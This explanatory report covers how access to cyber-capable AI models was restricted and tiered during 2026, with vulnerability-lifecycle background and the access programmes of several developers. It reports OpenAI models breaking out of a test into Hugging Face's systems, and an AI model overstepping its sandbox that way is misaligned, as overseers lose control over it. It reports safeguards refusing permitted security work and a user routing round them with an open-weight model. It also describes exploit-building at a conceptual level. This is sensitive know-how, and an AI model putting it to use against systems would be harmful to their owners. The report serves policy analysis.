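# Access to Dual-Use AI Cyber Capabilities and the Unequal Distribution of Defensive Security

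## Why the same AI skill serves attackers and defenders

A dual-use cyber capability is a skill, such as finding flaws in program code, that serves both attack and defence. Human specialists have always had such skills. During 2026 the developers of the most capable AI models began to limit who may use the models that are best at them, and the US government began to do the same in June. These limits keep some criminals and spies from using the models to break into computers, but they also keep hospitals, small software firms and whole countries from using them to repair those computers. Decisions about access therefore partly determine who is better protected.

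### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Many are small omissions. Suppose a clinic runs a program that receives messages over a network, and each message begins with the sender's name. The programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory for the name (a byte holds roughly one letter) but forgot to make the program check that the name fits before copying it there. Nobody notices for years because no sender's name is that long. But a "name" of 300 letters overwrites whatever the program keeps in the neighbouring memory. Usually the program crashes. In worse cases, a carefully built name overwrites the data that determines which instruction the computer runs next, and the sender takes over the machine. One line of code fixes the flaw by rejecting any message whose name is longer than 64 bytes.

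An exploit is the code or method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Here it would be the carefully built name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes noticing the missing check from building the input that exploits it, and points out that an attacker needs both skills.

Once somebody notices the clinic's flaw, handling it follows a fairly settled routine. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find flaws work with software makers. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the routine into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. An attacker has an opportunity in each phase.

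When the flaw is first discovered, it is a zero-day, meaning the program's maker does not know about it and no fix exists. If a criminal finds it first, the clinic has no fix to install and probably does not know it should be looking.

If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw first, they report it privately to the product's maker or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Secrecy gives the maker time to prepare a fix, but only limited protection. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cyber defence agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, gives two reasons why a long silence may not reduce risk: attackers may discover the same flaw independently, and the more people know the secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. Researchers therefore often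 set a deadline for publication. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to publish documents describing a selection of the flaws and exploits they were still keeping secret, each within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In the meantime they posted only a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, which let them prove later that they had the findings without revealing them now.

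Someone at the maker then has to check that the report is right and decide how urgent it is, and the flaw stays open while the report waits. Carlini and colleagues hired outside specialists to check reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers with unconfirmed claims. Partly because of these checks, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the model's potential vulnerability findings as of April 2026.

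Next the maker writes and tests a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and announces it. The announcement usually includes a CVE number, a standard public identifier for one specific flaw. Defenders need this information, but attackers can use it too. Anyone who compares the old version of the clinic's program with the new one will see the added length check and know where to send a long name. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They call a flaw at this stage an N-day, meaning that it is public and has a fix which many systems have not yet applied, and they consider it in some ways more dangerous than a zero-day. The attacker no longer has to find the flaw and only needs to turn the patch into a working exploit before people install it.

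CISA and its partners advise against "silent fixes", in which a maker includes a fix in an update without mentioning it, because customers who do not know that an update closes a security hole are much less likely to install it.

Installing the fix is the last phase and the one that protects the clinic. In CERT/CC's chart of roles, only the organisation that runs the software can act at this point; the finder, the maker and the coordinator have no tasks left. If the clinic has no technician, or cannot switch the program off for an afternoon, it can remain open for years to an attack through a flaw that its better-staffed neighbours fixed long ago.

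### What a code-capable model does

For a long time the search for flaws was partly automatic already. Fuzzers are tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. They are good at what random input can reach and poor at the rest. One flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe, in the video library FFmpeg, appears only when a single frame of video contains 65,536 separate slices. Ordinary video has a handful. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for 16 years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested software there is. (It was not a very dangerous flaw, and they doubted that anyone could build a working exploit for it.)

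A language model that is good with code works more like a human reviewer. The team gave Claude Mythos Preview a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. For example, it ranked code that interprets data from the internet above a list of constants. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on its own file. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and added diagnostic code if the result was unclear. It then either reported finding nothing or wrote a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and an input that triggers it. A final copy read each report and filtered out the trivial ones.

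Withholding source code does not stop AI models from finding flaws in software. Most commercial software reaches users only as compiled machine instructions, which people find very hard to read. Carlini and colleagues had a model reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled program, search that code for flaws, and check its findings against the original program. They report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way.

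The method can also find logic errors, such as a login page with a path around the password. A fuzzer misses these errors because they don't cause a crash. Finding them requires knowing what the code is meant to do, and the researchers found that the model could reliably compare that with what the code did. These findings are harder to confirm than memory errors like the clinic's, for which a standard tool can tell real faults from imagined ones almost perfectly.

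A model that has found a flaw in software can write either the fix or an exploit. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody at Anthropic explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. They say the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching. This is what one would expect, and if they are right, a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at repairing software but hopeless at attacking it.

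Defenders want to build exploits as well as find flaws, because an exploit is the best evidence that a flaw matters. Letting everybody search for flaws but only a few build exploits would therefore hold back defenders too, though there is some case for it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, names skill at building exploits, more than skill at finding flaws, as a main reason for not releasing Mythos Preview to everyone. A real bug similar to the clinic's shows how exploits help defenders. In FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers use, one piece of code copied incoming data into a space with room for 96 bytes, while the only length check let through up to about 400. The mistake remained in the code for 17 years. Somebody reading the source might have dismissed it as harmless, since FreeBSD has a standard protection against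 this type of overflow. The model's attempt at an exploit showed that the protection did not cover this piece of code, and that a stranger on the internet could take complete control of the server. A defender who couldn't build exploits would have had less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

The owner of the clinic's program might paste its code into an AI model and type "find the flaw in this code". An intruder with a copy of the program could paste in the same code and type the same words. The correct answer for both is that the program never checks the length of the name. The two differ only in what happens before the conversation and after it, when the owner adds a line to check the length and the intruder enters a long name to exploit the flaw.

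Wording does little to distinguish defenders from attackers, because anyone can type "my code" instead of "this code". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost this example: "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be the first step of a responsible repair or of a break-in. Even a request for a patch, which sounds purely defensive, reveals the flaw, since the patch shows where the check was missing. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal someone's login details, but much ordinary security work falls between plainly malicious and plainly defensive.

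Security testing had this problem before AI. CISA and its partners tell software makers to allow outside researchers a wide range of methods, including ones that imitate real attackers, because narrow rules would restrict only the researchers. They distinguish researchers from intruders by permission and restraint. The maker has said in advance that it will treat good-faith testing as authorised, and the researcher goes no further than needed to confirm that the flaw exists. A company can check both when a named person writes to it, but a model can't when it has only a paragraph of text and a file of code.

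A safeguard that relies on the text alone will therefore block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones, and the developer can only choose which mistake to make more often. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic says that its generally available models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they stop. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, recounts a case from that November in which a software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security holes in the engineer's own project. Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on one's own systems, but after Claude Code found a hole with a one-line fix, the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, and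 an intruder could have bypassed the safeguards about as easily. This is one person's experience, and the engineer did not say which Claude model was involved.

The other option is to vet the person instead of assessing the request. Vetting means asking who they are, what systems they are responsible for, and whether they have behaved well so far. It raises a question of fairness, since somebody has to decide who passes.

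### Five degrees of access

Several arrangements fall between giving a model to everyone and giving it to no one, and they differ in what an outsider can do and what the developer can still prevent.

| Degree of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Download the model's trained parameters, run them on their own machines, and alter them | Nothing, once copies are in circulation |
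| General release with safeguards | Use the model through a service that blocks some requests | The safeguards, and each user's account |
| Vetted access | After approval, use a version that blocks less | Who qualifies, and for what work |
| Outputs only | Receive findings, such as flaw reports or patches, without using the model | What the model examines, and who hears the results |
| No outside access | Nothing; only the organisation that holds the model uses it | Everything |

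GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so its developer could not have stopped the engineer in Cornelißen's story and could not stop an intruder either. Open release is also the only step on this list that a developer cannot reverse.

How far an AI skill can serve attackers or defenders depends more on a particular user's access than on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to all customers, while Mythos is available to organisations that have applied and qualified. OpenAI's models similarly refuse fewer requests from defenders the company has approved.

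Outputs-only access is easy to overlook. When a volunteer who maintains free software receives a flaw report that Anthropic's researchers produced with Mythos Preview, the volunteer and everyone who installs the resulting patch benefit. But the volunteer cannot ask the model follow-up questions, and if the researchers never examine a program, its users do not benefit.

### From April to November 2026

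OpenAI began a trial of vetted access on 5 February 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it put a safeguarded model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The same day, Anthropic gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. A US government directive interrupted access to both within days, and Anthropic restored it at the start of July. By 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, any customer could buy the safeguarded version, and organisations doing security work could apply for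 the less restricted one.

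## The case for withholding a model and the case for releasing it

Restricting a model hinders both attackers and defenders, so a developer has to compare the break-ins that a release would enable with the break-ins through flaws that defenders would have fixed with the model. Other companies with similar models complicate this comparison, so this paragraph leaves them out.

The arguments for withholding and releasing a model both depend on how much it changes what attackers and defenders can do. A gang that gets into clinics with stolen passwords gains little from a tool that finds flaws in code, and a clinic without a technician loses little when the developer denies it access, because it could not have acted on the findings. Access matters most to attackers who lack only skill, and to defenders who have the staff to fix flaws but not the expertise to find them.

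Vetting applicants can prevent more break-ins than open release, depending on how much harm dishonest users would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations want the model and 990 of them are honest. Each honest one would use it to prevent one break-in a year, and each of the ten dishonest ones would use it to cause 200. Giving everyone the model would prevent 990 break-ins and cause 2,000. If vetting stopped nine of the dishonest applicants but also turned away 300 honest ones, the model would prevent 690 break-ins and cause 200. But if each dishonest user would cause only 20 break-ins, open release would prevent a net 790, compared with 670 under vetting. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and much of the disagreement about release comes from different guesses about them.

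People also notice the harm from releasing a model more easily than the harm from withholding it. Investigators may trace a break-in to the model the intruder used, but hardly anybody will blame the restriction when an intruder breaks into a hospital's systems through a flaw that a restricted model would have caught. A developer that cares about its reputation therefore has some reason to give misuse too much weight.

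### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made an early choice of this kind in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. The company feared automated spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first and then released larger ones in stages. In November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two outside researchers had already published their own model of the same size.

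Critics took this as a sign that the fear had been exaggerated. They were probably right about GPT-2, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the public did not have the full model for most of that period. The case is also a poor guide to 2026. Withholding GPT-2 did little to hinder defenders, because people building detectors of machine-written text mainly needed samples, which OpenAI published. The feared harm was also largely speculative, whereas by April 2026 Anthropic could point to thousands of previously unknown flaws that its model had found in real software.

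### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, trace the term "differential access" to a report they helped write in May 2025. The term means shaping who can use cyber-capable AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. Two ways to do this are keeping attackers out and getting defenders to use the tools.

The 2025 report sets out three approaches, which become stricter as a model's capabilities grow:

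- **Promote Access** suits weaker capabilities. The developer opens the model to everybody, perhaps as open weights, and may add discounts or technical help for the defenders it most wants to reach.
- **Manage Access** sorts users into tiers. In the report's example, makers of operating systems get the model with minimal safeguards. Start-ups and independent researchers get a version that will write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but will not plan an attack on a named target. Everybody else gets the ordinary safeguarded model.
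- **Deny by Default** is for capabilities that could give a poorly funded hacker the power of a state. Only a few defenders get in, after rigorous checks and under continuous monitoring.

Even under Deny by Default, the researchers want some defenders to benefit. They criticized developers for often judging a capability by its harmful uses without asking whether important defenders could safely adopt it.

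A developer first assesses the model's cyber capabilities and sets a goal. It then selects defenders who could reach that goal, chooses one of the three approaches, plans the organisational side, and builds the technical controls. A vague goal, such as "reducing security flaws in open-source software", makes it hard to select defenders because it leaves many candidates. A more specific goal narrows the choice to programmers and the platforms they work on if the aim is to catch flaws as code is written, or to researchers who scan code in bulk if the aim is to clean up old code.

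For the first step, the researchers borrow a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), with 2 for an apprentice, 3 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 4 for an expert. A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The scale measures skill, and the researchers use it only as a stand-in for risk, which also depends on factors such as the cost of an attack and how well the victims can respond. They also warn developers to allow for what others may build on top of a model. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had already got existing models to complete complex attacks that the models could not complete alone, just by adding software around them.

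The developer then rates each defender on maturity (how secure the organisation already is and how readily it can adopt new tools) and criticality (how much other people depend on it). Generally, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to receive it. In the report's illustration, security firms, software suppliers and critical infrastructure would get access to a fairly high-risk model, but small businesses and the general public would not.

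The two ratings identify three kinds of defender that deserve priority. "Keystone Defenders", such as Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the larger security companies, are critical and mature. "Low-Maturity Critical Actors", such as power and water companies, are organisations that everybody depends on but that have old equipment and few specialists. "Force Multipliers", such as independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software, are mature but less critical. They are second in line for access, and would be among the first to lose it if a model became much more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

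The scheme is difficult to apply to low-maturity organisations. The researchers strongly recommend giving advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet basic standards of security and readiness, yet they put power and water companies in the first-priority group partly because such companies struggle to meet those standards. They propose giving the model to the suppliers that build and monitor a power company's systems, so that the company benefits from the suppliers' work. This is sensible, but it does little for an operator without a good supplier.

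A tool for finding flaws in code may also not be what these operators need most. The report compares five attacks on infrastructure and attributes all of them wholly or mostly to misconfiguration, meaning that a system was set up badly. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the remote login did not require a second proof of identity. Five chosen cases prove little in general, but a model that finds zero-days would not have been the obvious remedy there.

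The researchers end with four example schemes.

| Scheme | Approach | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established firms that protect the energy sector | Early access and higher usage limits, with government help to test and sell products |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage Access | Large numbers of vetted independent hackers and academics | Help that the model refuses to others, such as writing exploits, in return for closer monitoring |
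| Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small, trusted group of Keystone Defenders | Tools to find flaws before software ships and to patch faster |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Organisations that never use the model themselves | Reports of flaws, and simulated attacks of the kind a state might mount |

The last scheme, a form of outputs-only access, has drawbacks. For a realistic simulated attack, the organisation under test may have to let the model's owner into sensitive systems. If the owner is a government, the organisation may wonder whether officials will keep the flaws they find for their own use.

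### The danger of an offensive overhang

The strictest policy would be to give the model to nobody outside the company. The 2025 report's main objection is what it calls an "offensive overhang". If a developer refuses all defenders, they keep working with older tools. Meanwhile, some attackers acquire the same skill by using an open-weight model slightly behind the best, stealing the restricted one, or building their own, as an intelligence service might. They then attack software that nobody has examined with a comparable tool. In that case, withholding the model protects people for a while but leaves them worse prepared when the attacks come.

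OpenAI reasoned similarly when it began its trial of vetted access in February 2026. It expected many cyber-capable models from different providers, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and it wanted its own models to strengthen defence from the start.

The overhang argument depends on attackers catching up while defenders are still waiting. If a restriction kept the skill from everybody, there would be no overhang. The argument is also a stronger objection to withholding the model from everyone than to a programme for selected defenders, because a fix by Apple can reach every iPhone owner. Software that no selected defender maintains, such as a program used by only a few hundred clinics, would remain exposed. Widening the programme would cover more of this software, but it would also give thieves more targets to steal access from.

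Restricting a model helps only if defenders use the extra time. Ee and Kraprayoon draw a comparison with China's "zero Covid" policy. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but relatively few elderly people got vaccinated, the vaccines were weaker than Western ones, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. They still favour managed access as a way to give defenders time, but note that it delays useful products, widens the gap between those who have AI and those who don't, and makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a restricted model is as powerful as its maker claims.

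### Anthropic's case for a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities. Its approach looked much like the rapid response force. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which the 2025 report had named as possible members, all became partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* described the aim as giving the defenders of widely used infrastructure "a head start".

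The argument for restricting access is strongest where one repair protects many people. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. A small programme can capture much of the benefit if it picks organisations like these. A developer that starts small can also admit more users later, but it cannot take back an exploit that a criminal has already built.

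A wider release might not have sped up repairs much either. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. A thousand more teams searching open-source code would have made the queue longer for the volunteers who maintain it. This is a good argument about open-source code, but it doesn't apply to a company searching its own private code, which can fix what it finds without waiting for a volunteer.

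The weakest part of Anthropic's case is the number of defenders it left out. The same June announcement said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had the model, at most one in a thousand. Anthropic presented the limit as temporary and said it was working towards general access as quickly as it could. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which would leave the defenders still waiting little time to prepare.

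The condition for ending the restriction was also unclear. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. But Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards only a week later, which left little time to develop ones that met this standard.

The most likely explanation is the wording of the June statement, which called for safeguards that were both strong and precise. A safeguard that blocks most cyber work can be strong without being precise. If so, the June release gave the public the model's other abilities but withheld most of its cyber ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* supports this reading, since it describes the Fable models as a way to release capabilities of this level more broadly while blocking or limiting performance in risky areas. Most defenders therefore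 still lacked access to the cyber ability that the company had originally withheld.

### OpenAI's case for broad, verified access

A week after Anthropic's April announcement, OpenAI presented a different policy in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It named three principles: "democratized access" (making the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse), "iterative deployment" (releasing systems carefully and learning from how people use them), and investment in the wider community of defenders. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead, it wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time. It planned to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

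Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters more bluntly that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's action plan that spring also argued that it was wrong to restrict such systems to a limited group of approved partners and better to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

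This policy can reach organisations that a list of partners would miss. No company knows all the organisations whose software matters, and a small hospital supplier is unlikely to be on anybody's list. If the criteria are public, the supplier can apply without knowing anyone at the developer. OpenAI also argued that safeguards could not wait until models crossed a single future threshold, because people were already getting stronger results from existing models by building better software around them and letting them run for longer. If that is right, withholding the newest model deals with only part of the risk, and older models remain useful to both attackers and defenders.

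OpenAI followed the principle less closely with its most permissive models. At first it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the next such version, again in limited preview. OpenAI was therefore also deciding centrally who got the strongest tools. It had qualified the principle almost immediately, writing in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should be broad but should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

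A second difficulty, which better administration would not remove, is that proof of identity does not show what somebody intends to do, though it helps to punish them if they misuse the model. A thief can also steal an honest researcher's password. A developer with thousands of approved users therefore has to rely heavily on monitoring how they use the model.

The two companies faced somewhat different decisions in April. Anthropic had a new model that it considered a large jump in ability, while OpenAI had a more permissive version of GPT-5.4, a model already in broad use with safeguards. Their positions have since moved closer together. In June, Anthropic named wide access as its long-term aim. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a limited time in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become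 widely available. This resembles Anthropic's argument for a head start. The main disagreement left from the spring is over how to treat unknown defenders. Anthropic's original programme excluded them until the company invited them, while OpenAI's admitted them at a lower tier once they had proved their identity.

Some defenders could not use the model even if they had it, and Ee and Kraprayoon object that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection at the organisations that need it most. A regulated hospital, for example, needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into the hospital's work without interrupting care, and free usage credits do not provide them. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that developers design access programmes without a full view of the threats,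 some of which only governments with classified intelligence can see.

### When a company's own rules call for restriction

Both companies have written policies on dangerous capabilities, but the policies played very different roles in these decisions. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates each model's capabilities in several fields, including cybersecurity.

OpenAI classifies a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it can develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

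The "Critical" level is much more demanding. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

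These levels have affected how OpenAI develops and releases its models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High and sold them with safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI paused this training partly because of the possible Critical rating and partly because its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

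Neither rating forbids release, but each requires adequate safeguards, which can include vetting users. OpenAI's leaders judge whether the safeguards are adequate, with advice from an internal safety group. The definitions of the ratings also leave room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the High cyber threshold vague and questioned its emphasis on automation, since AI could make human hackers far more effective before it replaced them. OpenAI's later explanation partly addresses this concern by counting meaningful help with an intrusion towards the threshold. The commentary also said that the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, and a model has now reached it. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

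Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without such a trigger. According to the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. The capability thresholds discussed in Anthropic's history of the policy, which runs to the May 2026 version, concern chemical, biological and similar weapons and the automation of AI research (Anthropic, 2026). A revision that took effect on 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement, clarified that the company remains free to take measures the policy does not require, such as pausing development.

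This freedom allowed Anthropic to act on a danger that its written thresholds did not cover. It also meant that defenders outside the programme could not look up the conditions under which the company would admit them. The 2025 report had recommended that companies close this gap by stating in their policies which access scheme would start when a model reached a given level of cyber capability. OpenAI's framework comes closer to this than Anthropic's policy did in April, but it specifies only when safeguards must be in place, not which defenders should be allowed past them.

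## How developers decide who may use a restricted model

By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published terms for their access programmes, through which they vet users and grant them access to restricted models. The terms are fairly detailed about what an applicant must prove, but each company still reserves the final decision for itself.

### From invitations to applications

Anthropic itself chose the 200 or so Glasswing partners, looking for organisations whose code is so widely relied on that an attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic said the group it added in June came from more than 15 countries and filled gaps in the original membership, in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and hardware. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model.

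Everyone else could do little except lobby Anthropic for access, and organisations spent the two months after the April announcement doing so, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A large company that already knows people at Anthropic has an advantage in lobbying.

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with an automated identity check for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations that wanted more permissive models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It has since released a series of models trained for security work, each first to a small group. GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber had limited releases in the spring, and an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber went to only about 30 partners in June, CyberMaterial reported. In August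 OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red, and offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red users.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a select group of Red customers. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many exploits. OpenAI said all Red customers would get the model within weeks, though according to its help pages, they still need separate approval.

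In October, Anthropic moved from inviting users towards accepting applications. Until then, its Cyber Verification Program had offered only one level of reduced blocking, on the Opus and Sonnet models, which rank below Mythos. The program now has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page.

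Google launched its Fairwind Program in September. According to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the program had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. Partners got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google presented as much cheaper to run than the largest models, and CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws. By November, Shao writes, Google was also offering vetted defenders its much larger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, which suits existing customers. Cloud customers outside the program can use CodeMender with Google's publicly available models.

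### What approval unlocks

A developer can stop a model from helping with an attack by training it to refuse or by adding a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the suspicious ones. The developer can switch off the classifier for one customer, but has to train another version of the model to remove trained refusals.

Anthropic makes both Fable and Mythos from one model, mainly by adjusting the classifiers. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic sent requests that the classifiers flagged to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work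 would also go to the weaker model. Defenders whose requests are rerouted still get an answer, but the older model may miss a flaw that Fable could have found.

Most other users seem to lose very little from the split. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

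OpenAI changes both the classifiers and the training. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference between versions by counting how many advanced requests each would carry out, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
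| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue, classifiers removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference for requests like these, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI chose requests typical of Red users, so the test provides little evidence of how well Blue supports the code reviews and malware analysis it is intended for.

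An example from May shows what each access level adds. OpenAI asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The public GPT-5.5 declined, and at best offered safer help such as a scanner for affected versions. The version for vetted defenders wrote and tested the demonstration. OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live web address. The vetted version offered only to check whether the user's own systems were exposed, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and used it to break into a test service.

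Blue approval has become less useful as OpenAI's models have improved. OpenAI relaxes refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but users with only Blue approval face the same safeguards as the general public on the stronger GPT-6 Astra and on GPT-6.2. A freelance defender who has passed every check therefore gets no extra help from Astra, the company's best general model. OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed version of Astra to Blue users.

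The tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* all include the same models but allow different work. Defense Access covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds exploit writing and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as those that run power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

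### What applicants must prove

Individuals must prove their identity. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of the person's security work. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, hold a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login and cannot be copied remotely. The key reduces the risk of a thief taking over an approved account, which an identity check does not address.

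These checks require users to give up some privacy. When Anthropic changed its policy for consumer accounts, Techzine noted that the company might store an ID scan, a photo or video, and "facial geometry templates", which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym must decide whether to trust the developer with their name and face.

Organisations face a longer process. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the applicant fills in a form, an outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then assesses eligibility and suitability itself. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval. Google examines an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

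Anthropic is the most specific about the evidence applicants need. A company whose own staff test its defences can qualify for Red Team Access with either a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report, along with the name of the team's lead, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test, and proof of the team's skill. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent CVE credit (public recognition for finding a particular flaw). Smaller firms without such proof need at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent example of their work. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

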